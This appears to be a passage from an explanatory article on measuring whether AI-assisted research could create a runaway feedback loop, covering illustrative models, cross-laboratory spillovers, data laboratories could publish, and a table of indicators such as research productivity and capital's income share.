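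In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still shortens the time to a very high level of AI capability from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers for illustration, so these aren't forecasts. He also shows that R can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back as the remaining improvements get harder.

Measuring R at a single laboratory could miss a runaway loop that spans several. In a hypothetical pair of laboratories, each unit of improvement at one leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's own R is 0.6, but R for the pair is 1.1.

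Nobody has measured the parts of R separately. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI laboratories could publish to help, including:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would let outsiders estimate how fast algorithms are improving;
- total spending on research, with a suitable price index, because chips get cheaper quickly while salaries don't;
- how that spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI models that help with research, the last of which is almost unknown outside the laboratories;
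- randomised trials of how much more productive researchers become when they get a more capable model;
- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how well AI does on real training problems;
- managers' estimates of how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The trials would fill the biggest gap. Most existing studies compare people with AI to people without it, which measures the total benefit so far, but a feedback loop depends on how much the latest improvement adds. The managers' estimates would be cheaper but less reliable.

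No item on the list directly measures transmission. A laboratory could track it by recording which improvements its AI suggested, which of those worked in small experiments, and which also improved the next full-scale model.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that laboratories had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months. They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

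### Signs to watch

| Sign | What would confirm a runaway loop | What would count against it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with constant inputs | It speeds up through several generations of tools | It slows down | No known test |
| Research productivity | It keeps rising | It falls | Fell 18-fold in chips from 1971 to 2014; uncertain in AI |
| Gain from one AI model to the next (k) | It stays at 1 or above | It stays below 1 | About 0.56 on generous assumptions; other defensible assumptions give 0.19 to 1.2 |
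| Speed of AI progress | It keeps rising after allowing for staff and computing power | It levels off or returns to the old rate | 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic since October 2025 |
| Time per turn of the loop | It keeps shrinking | It reaches a minimum | Several years for chips, months for AI models |
| Researchers needed | Laboratories stop hiring and still speed up | Progress depends on continued hiring | Staff at leading AI laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 |
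| American productivity growth | It rises far above past peaks and keeps rising | It stays within its historical range | Roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Capital's share of income | It climbs quickly towards 80% | It levels off | About 46% in late 2025 |
| Information technology's share of investment | It keeps rising until it dominates | It falls back, as it did after 2000 | More than a fifth in early 2025 |
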